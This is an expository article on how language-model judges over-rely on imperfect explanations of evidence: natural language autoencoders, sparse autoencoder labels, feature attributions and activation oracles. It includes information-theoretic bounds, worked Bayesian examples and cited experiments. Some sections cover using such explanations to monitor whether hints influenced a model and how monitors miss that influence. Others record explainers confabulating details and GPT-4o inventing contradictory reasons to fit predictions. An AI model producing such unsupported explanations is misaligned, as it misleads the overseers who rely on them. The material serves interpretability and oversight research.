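# How an Imperfect Explanation Biases a Language Model That Relies on It

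## Explainers, readers and raw evidence

Language models often judge material using another tool's account of it. The tool might summarise a document, score an answer, label an image or rank the factors behind a prediction, and the language model works from that output, with or without the original material. Developers build systems like this for automated grading, medical imaging and data analysis. They are especially common in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because the original material there is a long list of numbers that nobody can read. A mistake in the account can carry over into the language model's judgement, and the model may have no way to detect the mistake.

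In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a small system of this kind. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, 31 multiple-choice exam questions in a row. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. Qwen sometimes got the last question wrong, and the researchers wanted to know whether the square had misled it or it would have made the same mistake anyway.

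To find out, they took Qwen's activation at the last square. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one position in the text. They passed it to a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from those words. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the description and estimated the probability that the square had influenced Qwen. It also had 48 descriptions from other cases, each labeled with the correct verdict.

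The researchers could check these estimates because they also ran Qwen without the square. The hint had influenced Qwen if Qwen picked the marked option with the square and the correct option without it, but not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer both times. They sampled each answer five times, dropped cases where fewer than four of the five agreed, and used 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

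Other systems have the same parts. The *raw evidence* is the original material being judged, here the activation. The *explainer* is whatever turns that evidence into an account of it, here the NLA. The *explanation* is that account as received by the *reader*, the language model that uses it to reach a judgement, here Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is also an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or classifies another system's output.

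In interpretability, a reader that takes in text cannot do much with an activation, so researchers who want to give it the raw evidence usually give it the transcript, which is the text that the examined model read and wrote. But the activation and the transcript may each contain useful information that is hard to get from the other. This problem mostly goes away when the evidence is a student's essay or an X-ray, because the reader can have the essay or image itself.

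### What the reader has in front of it

A reader can have only the evidence, only the explanation, or both. Opus 4.8 had only the explanation, since it worked from descriptions without the exam questions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared the other two conditions. The reader receives a transcript in which a model did something unexpected, together with a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It either works from the transcript alone or can also query an interpretability tool up to five times before answering.

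Comparing a reader's performance from the evidence alone with its performance from the explanation alone measures how well the explanation can replace the evidence, and the result depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of Qwen's own activations on that text. Qwen did better from the descriptions under almost all of the 32 wordings of the request. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which left less room for a description to improve its guesses.

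It may seem odd that a description can beat the text behind it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the formal limit. Let Y be the fact in question, T the transcript, h the activation and Z the explanation. If the transcript settles Y, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Each step of processing can lose information about Y but cannot create any. The inequality limits what a text contains, though, and a reader with limited computing power may fail to extract everything that is there. An explanation can therefore make a fact easier to use without containing more about it, and Qwen's better guesses are probably a case of this.

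Comparing a reader given only the evidence with one given both the evidence and an explanation measures something else. The second reader could ignore the explanation and answer as the first does. If its answers are worse, the explanation may well be poor, but the reader also could have done better by using only the evidence.

### Two faults that look alike

When such a system gives a wrong answer, the explanation may have left out something that was in the evidence or added something that was not. Alternatively, the reader may have had good evidence and followed the explanation anyway. The wrong answer looks the same in either case, but the fix differs, because even a more careful reader cannot recover a fact that the explanation left out.

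A hint experiment by Denamganaï is a fairly clean case of lost information. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of grading code that gave an answer away. For every prompt in which the hint changed the model's answer, a control prompt placed the same hint on the answer that the model gave without any hint. The two transcripts look alike, with a hint that names a letter and a model that gives that letter. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that works directly on the activation's numbers, could still tell them apart, with an AUC of 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.72 on another. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

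Yet none of the 465 NLA explanations of those activations mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. An LLM judge did no better with them than with explanations from other prompts, and a more careful reading would hardly have helped. The result was the same for a second model, Gemma-3-12B, whose activations held the information more clearly. The explanations covered only one position in the text, so explanations of other positions might still mention the hint.

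Explainers also invent details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA run on a passage about Korean historical records. The NLA's description referred to a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage does not mention. Fluent content in an explanation that the evidence does not support, or that it contradicts, is called *confabulation*.

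The reader's fault is *over-reliance*, giving an explanation more weight than its accuracy and new information warrant. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues describe, Gemma-3-27B had a set of tools for the streaming site Twitch. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name occurred once in the prompt, as the default value of a setting in an unrelated tool. Gemma had copied it, and when the researchers changed the default, the behaviour disappeared.

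A reader with only the transcript noticed where the name came from and put the probability that this edit would matter at 0.56. When the reader also had NLA descriptions, it saw phrases about famous streamers, concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity (xqc is one), and lowered its estimate to 0.32. The explainer's misleading description was partly responsible, but the default value was still in the transcript. This is a single case that the researchers selected, and the original estimate of 0.56 was not confident.

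The averages are better evidence that readers differ. On 1,294 proposed edits, access to NLA descriptions lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's AUC from 0.793 to 0.654, GPT-5.5's from 0.819 to 0.812, and Opus 4.8's from 0.814 to 0.808. All three had the same transcripts and the same tool. Each chose which positions to ask about, so the descriptions were not identical, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Much of Gemini's drop probably comes from how it used the descriptions.

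### Kinds of explainer

*Feature attribution* methods, such as the popular SHAP and LIME, score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The scores are hard for non-specialists to interpret, so Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, had GPT-4o turn them into a story. In one example, the scores ranked a basketball player's position among the main factors behind a prediction of high salary. GPT-4o added that players in this position "often command higher salaries", a kind of reason that importance scores don't contain.

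A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) splits an activation into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The features have no names, so a person or a model has to label each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Errors can come from the split or from the labels. Karvonen and colleagues gave their readers the labels of the 15 most active features at each chosen position.

Natural language autoencoders produce free text without needing a question. Since no one knows what an activation encodes, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* treats a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving little weight to any single claim unless it recurs across positions.

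An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model playing the game Taboo, which has to lead the user to the word "tree" without using it. The oracle reveals the word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, and such an answer looks just like insight into the model.

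Lastly, a model can *explain its own answer*, and it doesn't need special access to its own workings to do so. In the study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained on data about their own behaviour predicted that behaviour no better than other models trained on the same data. Without such training, Qwen3-8B was useless as an explainer, because when asked whether removing a hint would change its answer, it said yes in at least 99% of cases, whether or not the hint had mattered.

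### Anchoring, and how an explanation differs from a random number

Psychologists call the pull of an earlier value on a later judgement *anchoring*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts their experiment. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. The 20-point gap between the estimates was a little over a third of the 55-point gap on the wheel. The proposed explanation is that people start from the number they saw and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Later studies found anchoring in courtroom sentencing, negotiation and property valuation, even among experts and people who knew about the effect.

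A spun wheel has no bearing on the membership of the United Nations, so it should have no influence on the estimates, and the whole 20-point difference is error. The influence of an explanation is harder to assess, because explanations usually come from the evidence and carry some information about it. Anchoring here means the part of a shift beyond what the earlier value or claim justifies, so measuring it requires some idea of how much of the shift was justified.

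The experiments of Kapetanovic and colleagues fall between the two. They had language models score answers from 0 to 5, with the answer always in the prompt, and sometimes added a "prior score" drawn at random from below 4, which was as uninformative as the wheel. But the models could not have detected this, because the prompt presented the score as a genuine earlier evaluation, and real earlier evaluations are often informative. Kapetanovic and colleagues note research on human raters in which earlier scores help when individual ratings are noisy.

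Following an explanation can also correct a mistake. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a user pasted code from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a finished application. Gemma wrongly explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Given only the transcript, the reader attributed the error to the surrounding decompiler output. The NLA descriptions contained many phrases about preventing optimisation and nothing specific to decompilers, so the reader concluded instead that Gemma had memorised the association. This was correct, since Gemma gave the same explanation when shown the snippet alone. The reader's probability for the true claim rose from 0.25 to 0.72.

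This is a *helpful flip*, a wrong answer that turns right once the reader sees the explanation. The Twitch case is a *harmful flip*, a right answer that turns wrong. In both cases, the reader saw a theme in the descriptions and moved its answer towards it. Across a larger set of edits, an LLM judge found at least one supporting clue in the descriptions for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. The descriptions were therefore better than chance, but little in them was new to a reader that already had the transcript.

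## How much an explanation should count

To call a reader biased, we need a standard for how much the explanation should have changed its conclusions. The simplest standard is an ideal reader, which has the raw evidence and draws every correct inference from it. An explanation of that evidence should not change this reader's conclusions at all.

### A reader that misses nothing

Let Y be the truth, X the raw evidence and Z an explanation that the explainer computes from X alone. The explainer may add noise or errors, but its only route to Y runs through X, so Z and Y are independent given X. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, state what follows, the *data processing inequality*:

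I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

This is the general form of the limit that the previous section gave for NLA descriptions. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, proves it by splitting up the information that X and Z carry together in two ways:

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z)

The term I(Y; Z | X) is the information about Y that the explanation Z adds for a reader that already has the evidence X. It is zero because Z and Y are independent given X. The term I(Y; X | Z) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

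For a reader with both X and Z, the zero matters more than the inequality. It means that P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X), so the right answer to the question is the same with or without the explanation, however good the explanation is. For example, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses contains everything in the full list that is useful for estimating the coin's bias. Statisticians call such a summary *sufficient*. It can replace the list without loss, but it adds nothing for someone who has the list and can count.

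In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to people who receive advice from an AI. The AI's recommendation can help them because the AI has its own model of the problem. An explanation is only a "garbling" of the case and the recommendation, meaning it adds no information to them, so it cannot change the decision of a fully rational person who already has both.

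### What real readers can gain

Real readers miss things. A calculator's output depends only on the sum that someone typed in, so to an ideal reader it is worthless, but a model that is bad at arithmetic will do better with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They replace the ideal reader with a set V of prediction rules that a limited reader can actually use, and define usable information as

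I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth) that any rule in V can achieve, with or without X. An encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, but it has almost no usable information for a reader that cannot break the cipher. Decrypting it creates usable information, so the data processing inequality fails for limited readers.

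The result that usable information is never negative depends on a condition that Xu and colleagues call "optional ignorance": the reader must be able to ignore the input and predict as if it were not there. A language model has no built-in way to do this, so an extra explanation can make its predictions worse. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models had to find their way to a target, and two of them, Command A and GPT-4.1-mini, reached fewer targets with the full map and misleading directions than with the map alone. They did worse where the false route started with a different step from the right one. Where the two routes began the same way, the misleading directions seemed to help, although those cases used different maps. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, for the case-by-case version of the measure, that even a reader that uses its inputs well on average can do worse with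 them in a particular case.

An explanation may also draw on information that the reader doesn't have. For example, the output of a tool trained on many labeled X-rays depends on its training as well as the scan. In interpretability, the extra information can come from the examined model's weights. Denamganaï points out that the transcript and the weights together determine every activation, so a reader that had both could in principle compute the activations. Actual readers don't have the weights, so an activation can reveal things that the transcript does not, such as a disposition that the model acquired in fine-tuning. An explanation should count more on questions about such things than on questions that the transcript already settles.

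### A worked example

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. The reader, working from the evidence alone, is right 85% of the time. The explainer is right 75% of the time, and its errors are independent of the reader's. Bayes' rule gives each answer a weight equal to its log-odds of being right:

- reader: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73
- explainer: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

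If the two agree, the weights add up to 2.83, or a probability of 0.94. If they conflict, the reader's answer is ahead by 0.64, or a probability of 0.65. The reader should therefore keep its answer when there is a conflict, but be a lot less confident in it.

If the reader gives the explainer twice its proper weight, it compares 1.73 for its own judgment with 2.20 for the explainer's, and switches to the explainer's answer in every conflict. Conflicts make up 32.5% of all cases, and the reader was originally right in about two thirds of them. Its accuracy falls from 85% to the explainer's 75%, the same as if it had never looked at the evidence.

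In this example, the explainer can improve the reader's confidence in its answers but never the answers themselves, because the example unrealistically makes the reader equally confident in every case. Suppose instead that the reader is right on 95% of the easy cases, which are three quarters of the total, and on 55% of the hard ones. Its average accuracy is still 85%. If the explainer is right 75% of the time on both kinds, the reader should switch to the explainer's answer whenever they disagree on a hard case, but keep its own answer on easy cases. This raises the reader's accuracy to 90%. In general, if their errors are independent, the reader should follow the explainer whenever the explainer's accuracy is higher than the reader's confidence in its own answer.

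### Shared mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that two models make errors independently when they learned from similar data. In the example, this assumption means that the explainer is right on 75% of the cases that the reader gets wrong. The table shows the effect of lowering that figure while keeping the reader's overall accuracy at 85% and the explainer's at 75%.

| Explainer's accuracy where the reader is wrong | Cases in conflict | Reader's answer right in a conflict | Shared answer right when they agree |
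|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (independent errors) | 32.5% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 83% |

In the middle row, the explainer's proper weight in a conflict drops from 1.10 to 0.89. Its weight when it agrees with the reader drops much further, to 0.46, because both may have made the same mistake. The bottom row is an extreme case in which the explainer disagrees only when it is wrong. The reader should then become more confident in its answer when the explainer disagrees and slightly less confident when it agrees.

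Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Using a reader and an explainer from different companies may therefore help less than hoped.

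These figures don't fill in the table, which depends on how often two models get the same question wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides a little evidence. In its small sample of 46 hard science questions, all four models tested got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident.

Readers also accept mistakes they would make themselves more readily than other mistakes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, first found each model's most common wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, then presented it as a suggestion from a tool or user. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical error 65% of the time and comparable wrong numbers only 6% of the time. This is partly reasonable, since a reader should be easier to convince of something it already considered likely. But an explainer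 that tends to make the same mistakes as the reader does more harm than its error rate suggests.

### A definition of over-reliance

A high rate of agreement between the reader and the explainer does not by itself show over-reliance. In the example with independent errors, they agree in 67.5% of cases without either influencing the other, and shared mistakes raise that to 75% or 90%.

A changed answer is better evidence of influence, though some answers change without it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B each question twice. In one condition, they showed it neither advice nor its first answer, and the averages they report imply that it still changed roughly one answer in eight.

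Influence is not necessarily bias either. In the version of the example with easy and hard cases, the reader that follows the best possible rule changes 11.9% of its answers. Most of these changes are helpful flips, but 3.4% of all its answers go from right to wrong. Trusting the explainer less would lower the reader's accuracy, even though the harmful flips alone would make it seem that the reader trusts the explainer too much.

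The same problem affects a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions, and data from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) can illustrate why. People received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They accepted about 61% of its wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance, but they also rejected 28% of its correct advice. They ended up right about 64% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the advice.

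Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which the decision-maker takes the AI's answer. A decision-maker over-relies when this level is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker choosing between the same two answers with the same information. In the worked example, the right level is 0% if the reader is equally confident in every case, and 37% with the mix of easy and hard cases.

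For a language model, this gives a definition of over-reliance that researchers can apply to labeled test cases. They run the reader on the evidence alone and record its answers and confidence. They then add the explanation, take the cases where the explainer's answer differs from the reader's original one, and group them by the reader's original confidence. *The reader over-relies on the explainer if it switches more often than it should, given which of the two is usually right in each group.* Because the groups contain only disagreements, researchers don't need to estimate shared mistakes separately. If the reader gives probabilities, the equivalent test is whether its log-odds moved further than the explainer's record in such cases justifies.

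Switching at the right overall rate is not enough, because a reader can still switch in the wrong cases. If the reader in the example switched in 37% of conflicts chosen at random, its reliance level would be perfect, but its accuracy would be 81% instead of 90%. Guo and colleagues call this loss of accuracy *discrimination loss*, and distinguish it from *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.

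Relying on an explanation too often and relying on it in the wrong cases need different fixes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. They found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this did little harm. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The conditions in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also mainly changed how often people followed the advice. In one condition, people accepted 68% of the correct advice and rejected 44% of the wrong advice. In another, they accepted 77% and rejected 35%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same distinction with signal detection theory, and finds that a general tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. A warning to trust the explainer less would probably affect how often a reader follows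 it overall, and could easily make the reader less accurate.

Every text is different, so researchers cannot observe how often each answer is right for a given text. Guo and colleagues instead put bounds on the ideal performance. Treating the test sample as the whole population gives a figure that is too high, and grouping similar cases together gives one that is too low. Grouping by confidence also gives too low a figure, since a more skilled reader might find better groups.

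### Weight of advice

Many judgements are numbers, such as a grade or a forecast. For these, research on human advice-taking uses the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts and then revised them. On average, they gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert.

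Whether such weights are too high depends on the size of the errors. If the initial estimate and the advice have typical errors r and e, with correlation ρ and no systematic bias, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

w = (r² − ρre) / (r² + e² − 2ρre)

Two equally good, independent estimates should get equal weight, so w, the best weight for the advice, is 0.5. If the advice's typical error is twice that of the other estimate, w is 0.2, and if the errors also have a correlation of 0.5, w is 0. So a weight of 0.41 could be too low or far too high.

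*Human aversion?* (2025) gives an LLM advice from two advisers, labelled as human, as machine learning models or not at all. It measures the LLM's weight on each adviser by how close the final prediction is to that adviser's advice. Closeness alone has the same weakness as agreement, since the model might have made that prediction without the advice.

### How language models weigh advice

Kumaran and colleagues stated the adviser's accuracy, so it did not have to be estimated. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Bayes' rule gives the confidence Gemma should then have. When Gemma's original answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far.

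By the rule from the worked example, Gemma should have switched only when its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. Instead, it switched more than half the time until its confidence reached 77% with an adviser that was right 50% of the time, 92% with a 60% adviser, and 96% with a 70% adviser. The 50% adviser was no better than a coin toss. Gemma was also told that the other model had trained on the same data, so the two could share mistakes, which was a reason, if anything, to switch less often.

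Showing Gemma its original answer had the opposite effect. It switched in 39% of the cases with opposing advice, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. How much a model defers depends a good deal on what is in the prompt.

Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight models give their own initial view. In log-odds, a rational reader adds new evidence to its initial view, so a difference of 1 at the start should still be a difference of 1 at the end. Nine models doing arithmetic kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of that difference, and they kept less when the suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user. A reader that undervalues its own view can defer too much even if it judges the explainer correctly. In the worked example, a reader that kept 0.4 of its initial 1.73 would have 0.69 left, which is less than the explainer's 1.10, so it would defer to the explainer in every conflict.

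Some of this discounting may be sensible, because models are often overconfident. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma's log-odds by 3.3 before its confidence matched its accuracy. But overconfidence can't explain another result from Kawada and Kellis. In logic puzzles, models first judged whether a proposed solution was valid. When later given a solution they had correctly rejected, they adopted it 93% to 100% of the time.

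Whether a reader is better off with an explainer depends on how it responds to right and wrong explanations. Kawada and Kellis derive a break-even point. If the reader's accuracy is G on its own, P⁺ with a correct suggestion and P⁻ with a wrong one, then, as long as P⁺ is higher than P⁻, the source helps when its accuracy exceeds

(G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

A reader that adopts every suggestion is always right when the suggestion is right (P⁺ = 1) and always wrong when it is wrong (P⁻ = 0), so the source helps only if it is more accurate than the reader. The 75% explainer would therefore hurt the 85% reader but help one that is right 60% of the time. On problems that models could almost never solve, even a wrong answer close to the truth raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it pointed them to the right range. On problems that they always solved, similar wrong answers cut their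 accuracy to 41%.

No fixed policy of trusting or ignoring a source was best across all the problems. But when the source was right 80% of the time and the problems were spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, always consulting it did at most 9.5 percentage points worse than consulting it only where it helped, while never consulting it did 18 to 35 points worse.

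## Where explanations depart from the evidence

How much an explanation should count depends on how often it is wrong, and errors can enter before anyone reads it. An explainer can select the wrong parts of the evidence, and a language model that turns the explainer's output into prose can add claims that the output did not contain. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation directly into prose, but their training rewards something other than accuracy.

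### Preferences in feature attribution

Feature attribution methods often identify different words as important, even for the same input and model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for one possible cause, the methods' built-in biases toward certain positions and words. They generated random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, and labelled them at random, so that no token could help predict the label. They then trained BERT, a small language model, and its successor ModernBERT to predict the labels, ten times each from different random starting points. The models did no better than chance.

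Six attribution methods, including LIME and a variant of SHAP, then picked the most important token in each text. An unbiased method would pick every position equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, Vanilla Gradient scored 0.66 and strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.16, but it somewhat favoured full stops over commas. The two methods would therefore give a reader different explanations of a decision that had no basis in the text.

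Some of the bias came from the models, since BERT mostly led to stronger position preferences and ModernBERT to stronger token preferences. But the explanation methods disagreed about the same trained models, so they must have added some bias too. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased on position in all six pairings of model and dataset, and on tokens in four. Disagreeing with the other methods is therefore a reason to suspect a method of bias, though agreement was a less reliable sign that methods were unbiased.

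Two standard checks of attribution quality did not detect the problem. They remove either the highlighted token or everything around it, and measure how much the prediction changes. All six methods, including Vanilla Gradient, scored close to zero because the models had not learned anything that removing a token would affect.

The preferences were mostly weaker when the text contained a real signal. In a second task, the models learned almost perfectly to recognise causal language in texts of three sentences. The researchers put each set of sentences in all six possible orders, so the token with the highest attribution should have fallen in each position a third of the time. Attributions for BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal language. A reader should probably be most careful with attributions when the model is weak or the input has no clear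 signal.

### From scores to prose

A list of scores at least shows when two factors are nearly tied, but a language model can easily lose this information when it turns the scores into a story. GPT-4o did this in Cedro and Martens's basketball example. The highest score, 0.615, was for the position power forward-center, and the second highest, 0.599, was for small forward, the player's position. GPT-4o called small forward central to the prediction and didn't mention power forward-center.

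Cedro and Martens encouraged this kind of writing by instructing GPT-4o to tell an engaging story, leave out the importance scores, suggest why each feature pushed the prediction in a certain direction, and try to bring in outside knowledge. The scores don't show which direction a feature pushed the prediction, so GPT-4o had to infer it from the other data in the prompt or from what it had learned about basketball in training.

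The published examples show how unreliable these reasons can be. In the basketball example, GPT-4o explained the predicted high salary by stating that small forwards often earn more. For another small forward, whose predicted salary was low, it wrote that the position "is less frequently associated with a high salary". Both players come from the same dataset, so at least one reason must be wrong. GPT-4o seems to have generated them to fit the predictions.

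Twenty machine learning researchers and practitioners nevertheless rated the stories more convincing than the scores and a diagram (3.8 compared with 3.2 out of 5) and easier to understand (4.3 compared with 3.3). The survey did not test whether the stories were correct.

The labels of sparse autoencoder features have a related weakness. Researchers test a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this test by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature represents, and may then fail on different data.

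### How an NLA learns to write

An NLA consists of two models, a *verbaliser* that writes an explanation of an activation and a *reconstructor* that rebuilds the activation from that explanation. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. The verbaliser receives the activation in its prompt, in place of a word.

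At first the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in that position, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 many pieces of text and ask it to guess which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to produce Claude's guess from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guess. Claude can see the text, so it can quote names and phrases that the activation may not contain. The verbaliser has to imitate this style from the activation alone, so the warm start probably teaches it to make up details.

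The next stage is reinforcement learning. For an activation h, the verbaliser writes several explanations. The reconstructor turns each explanation z into a vector ĥ(z), and the explanation's reward is

r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the reward. Training makes the better-scoring explanations more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the new explanations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the warm start. Researchers track progress with the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

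No step in this process checks the explanation against the text, which the reconstructor never receives. A claim affects the reward only by changing the reconstructed vector, and a false claim on the right theme may well move that vector closer to the target.

Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented explanation, according to which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one would change the reward only to the extent that the new wording changed the vector.

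Training puts some pressure on explanations to be true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim related to the text also hurt more than losing an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed about the same as training went on, though the first trend might suggest it would fall.

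In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested the pressure more directly by changing the warm start. They first added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps, since it took up space without improving the reconstruction.

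Claude was then asked to write only false statements loosely related to the text. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normally trained one, though an LLM judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, meaning true of the text. In the normally trained NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Training therefore did little to remove false statements, although it was good at removing useless ones.

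An NLA can reconstruct activations this well from false claims partly because some of what it writes is true. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, which covers those words, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also differ from text to text in ways the reconstructor can learn to use. Zhang and Turner used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so their percentages may not apply to larger NLAs.

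### Useful and mostly unsupported

An explanation can therefore be informative and inaccurate at the same time, and a single quality score would hide this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used three separate LLM judges, each with access to different material:

- The *utility judge* has only the explanation and a question. It answers questions about the text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, picks the true continuation from ten candidates, and predicts whether the model answered a request, refused or asked for clarification.
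- The *source-support judge* has the explanation and the text. It splits the explanation into separate claims and labels each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, with a quotation from the text for the first two.
- The *writing judge* has only the explanation and counts unclear wording, internal contradictions and padding.

One example text gives a performer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly identified the passage as being about someone's real name, but it gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The source-support judge flagged these names as invented, and the writing judge flagged them as inconsistent.

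Lek and colleagues applied the judges to the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

| Model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of explanation taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
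| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The two halves of the table are compatible because most of the questions don't depend on details. An explanation with the wrong names can still reveal that a passage is a biography in the past tense, which is often enough to pick the right continuation out of ten. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Zhang and Turner report, fit this pattern. An LLM judge found 64% of claims about themes plausible, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Denamganaï similarly argues that when a monitor must pick the right account from several, false claims do no harm as long as the true ones distinguish that account from the others.

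### Hard-negative explanations

The utility judge might do well just by learning the topic. To test for this, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share all their words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different. For each text, the judge answers the question once with the *matched* explanation, from that text, and once with the *hard-negative* explanation, from the other text. The score is

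log [p(right answer | matched explanation) / p(right answer | hard-negative explanation)]

If both explanations mention only that someone lent a book, the two probabilities are equal and the score is 0. A positive score means the explanations contain something specific to their own texts.

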